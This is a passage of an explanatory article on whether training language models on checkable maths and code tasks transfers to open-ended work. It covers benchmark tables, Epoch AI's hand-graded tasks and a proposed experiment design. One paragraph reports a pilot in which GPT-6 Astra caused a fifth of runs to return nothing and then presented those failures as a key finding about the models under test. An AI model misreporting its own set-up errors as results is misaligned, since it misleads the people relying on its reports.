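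The table shows results in per cent. HumanEval tests programming. On AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, a judge model compares the tested model's answers to open-ended requests with answers from versions of GPT-4.

| Training | MATH-500 | HumanEval | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Reinforcement learning, mathematics | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Reinforcement learning, chat | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |
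| Imitation, mathematics | 65.8 | 62.2 | 5.2 | 25.5 |
| Imitation, chat | 46.2 | 64.6 | 2.6 | 12.6 |

Reinforcement learning on mathematics greatly improved open-ended answers, while imitating mathematics solutions hardly changed them. Imitating conversations made them worse, halving the Arena-Hard score. This doesn't show that reinforcement learning always transfers better than imitation, because the imitation runs went badly even on their own subject. After imitating mathematics solutions, the model scored 10.1% on GPQA-Diamond, down from 43.4%. Guessing on that four-option test would score about 25%, so the model probably often failed to give an answer the scoring program could read.

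Some of the gain from reinforcement learning on mathematics may have come simply from the model learning to finish its answers. Before training, 25.6% of its Arena-Hard answers hit the length limit, compared with 3.2% afterward.

Yin and colleagues also trained a larger Qwen model and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which had already been trained as an assistant. One way to measure transfer is to divide the gain from training on mathematics by the gain from training directly on chat.

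| Starting model | AlpacaEval 2: gain from mathematics ÷ gain from chat | Arena-Hard: gain from mathematics ÷ gain from chat |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 25.6 ÷ 56.9 = 45% | 37.7 ÷ 52.9 = 71% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 21.4 ÷ 49.4 = 43% | 23.4 ÷ 39.5 = 59% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 2.5 ÷ 14.3 = 17% | 1.2 ÷ 19.9 = 6% |

Training on mathematics barely improved the Llama model on open-ended requests, although chat training showed that it had plenty of room to improve. The Llama result is the better guide for a company whose model can already hold a conversation. However, the Llama model also learned less mathematics, so it had less to carry over. Its MATH-500 score rose by 3.2 points, compared with 8.2 for the smaller Qwen model.

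More practice on checkable tasks might not help much. The smaller Qwen model scored 27.2% on AlpacaEval 2 a third of the way through training on mathematics and 29.9% at the end. Over the same period, the copy training on chat rose from 42.4% to 61.2%. Other researchers trained General-Reasoner-4B from the same base model on 46 times as many checkable questions from many subjects, and it scored 30.3%.

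These experiments do not test the optimists' main claim, because the models wrote short answers without tools or extended reasoning. Planning and self-correction matter most on long tasks, and a model that answers in one go has little chance to use either. Each run also took only about three hours on eight graphics processors, which is tiny by a large developer's standards.

### Transfer in the other direction

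The copy trained on chat did almost as well on MATH-500 as the one trained on mathematics, although only 4.4% of the chat prompts were about mathematics or statistics. It fell behind mainly on the hardest competition problems, scoring 11.7% against 14.3%. In another case of open-ended practice helping on a checkable test, Gunjal and colleagues' rubric training also raised scores on multiple-choice science questions.

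In Yin and colleagues' study, the reward that was harder to build improved performance on both checkable and open-ended tasks, while the easier one missed much of the possible improvement on open-ended tasks. This weakens the case that easily built rewards are enough. The reward model had learned from a large collection of human preferences before these runs began, so the 5,000 chat prompts are only a small part of the work needed to build it.

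The mathematics scores may also be similar because almost any kind of training would have brought out some of the model's ability. Qwen models can improve at mathematics even with random rewards, and this study had no random-reward control. The improvement went beyond tidier formatting, since reasoning errors on MATH-500 fell from 26.6% to about 20% in both copies.

Other runs help explain why the answer check improved conversation less. When Yin and colleagues replaced it with the reward model on the same mathematics problems, the AlpacaEval 2 score rose by only 4.4 points. With checkable questions from a wider range of subjects, the same change added 12.7 points. Correct solutions to a competition problem differ little in ways a reader would care about, so scoring them with a reward model adds little. Answers to broader questions differ more, but an answer check scores only the final result.

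### When open-ended quality fell

Practice on checkable tasks can also undo earlier progress. After the smaller Qwen model had trained on chat, a further round of training on mathematics lowered its AlpacaEval 2 score from 61.2% to 52.2%. Its Arena-Hard score barely changed, from 79.4% to 80.2%. A further round on checkable questions from many subjects lowered each score by less than a point.

Mixing the two kinds of task led to a similar drop in chat performance. Yin and colleagues trained two copies of a model on half mathematics and half chat. The copy scored entirely by the reward model reached 54.0% on AlpacaEval 2. The copy scored by the answer check on the mathematics half reached 46.5%, though it did slightly better at mathematics.

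Two repeat runs of one mixed recipe differed by only 1.5 points on AlpacaEval 2, so losses of 7 to 9 points are probably more than chance. But the losses appeared on only one of the two open-ended tests, and Yin and colleagues ran each of these comparisons once. Both tests also relied on a judge model for scoring. A second judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash, confirmed that the chat-trained copy beat the mathematics-trained one, but it did not score the runs in which quality fell.

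### Similar benchmark scores and different work

Tests of larger models are less controlled but use more realistic tasks. The research group Epoch AI gave models jobs from its own staff's work and graded the results by hand. The October round tested six models on 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). The score is the share of rubric items that the output met, and the rubric uses the criteria on which Epoch would evaluate an employee.

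In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra both averaged 65%. Epoch would have rejected or revised every output, so this score does not mean that the models automated 65% of the work. The models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that called for judgement.

In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22% of runs returned no answer, then reported these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. A programmer who saw a fifth of a program's runs return nothing would suspect the set-up first. GPT-6 Astra writes good code, but any debugging habits it had learned from coding did not help it here.

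Newer versions took part in the November round. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that the two models roughly tie at the top of Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. But on the hand-graded work, Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. None of the six models met the staff standard on any task, although two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings.

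Benchmarks mostly cover tasks that are easy to grade. A 17-point gap between two models with similar benchmark scores therefore suggests that skill on checkable tasks doesn't fully determine how well a model does open-ended work. The gap doesn't show how much of that skill carries over. Anthropic may have trained Fable 5.2 on more open-ended tasks or used better rewards for them, but neither company publishes enough to tell.

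Two models with the same index score can also differ on individual checkable subjects. Lee found in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra was two points ahead of Fable 5.1 overall but three points behind on software. If Epoch's tasks depend more on some checkable skills than others, two models tied on the index could perform differently on those tasks even if every skill carried over fully.

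The models also preferred their own output to better human work, so a company couldn't rely on such a model instead of specialists to judge its supplier reports.

### What a gap can and can't show

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) think there is a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. Most tests of whether AI could soon automate AI research use tasks whose success is easy to verify, and AI has progressed rapidly on these. In the first open-ended tests by Kapoor and colleagues, frontier agents wrote research papers that expert reviewers unambiguously rejected.

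The rejections show that the agents' research was not good enough, but one round of tests can't show that the gap is growing. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the tests regularly with better models, which would show the trend.

Skills could carry over substantially even if the gap between scores on checkable tasks and other tasks grew. Suppose a model scores 40 on both code and reports, then trains only on code and scores 90 on code and 50 on reports. The gap has grown from 0 to 40 points, yet the model improved by 10 points on reports without training on them. If another model rises from 40 to 90 on both, but its developer also trained it on reports with a good rubric, that training could account for all 50 points gained on reports. Developers usually train on both kinds of task, so we can't tell from the scores of released models how much carried over.

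Measuring transfer requires copies of one model that differ only in their training. For the supplier report, the test could work as follows:

1. Researchers start with a model that already works as an assistant and can use tools, so that learning to finish an answer doesn't count as transfer.
2. One copy trains on mathematics and code with accurate checks. A second trains on the same problems with random rewards. A third trains on business reports with the best available rubric and the same amount of computing. A fourth gets no further training.
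3. Each copy writes reports for 400 new requests. Specialists compare each report with a fixed reference report, without knowing which copy wrote it.
4. The researchers repeat the comparison after several amounts of training, to see whether any transfer levels off.

Suppose the specialists prefer the untrained copy's reports 40% of the time, the random-reward copy's 42%, the mathematics copy's 50% and the report-trained copy's 60%. Training on mathematics and code then produced half the gain of training on reports (10 points out of 20), and 8 of those 10 points depended on the rewards being correct. With 400 reports per copy, the difference between two copies has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so the researchers could easily miss a transfer of less than 7 points.

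The specialists should also mark accuracy, evidence and the recommendation separately. The copy trained on mathematics and code might misread fewer price tables but still choose the wrong supplier, and a single overall score would hide that.
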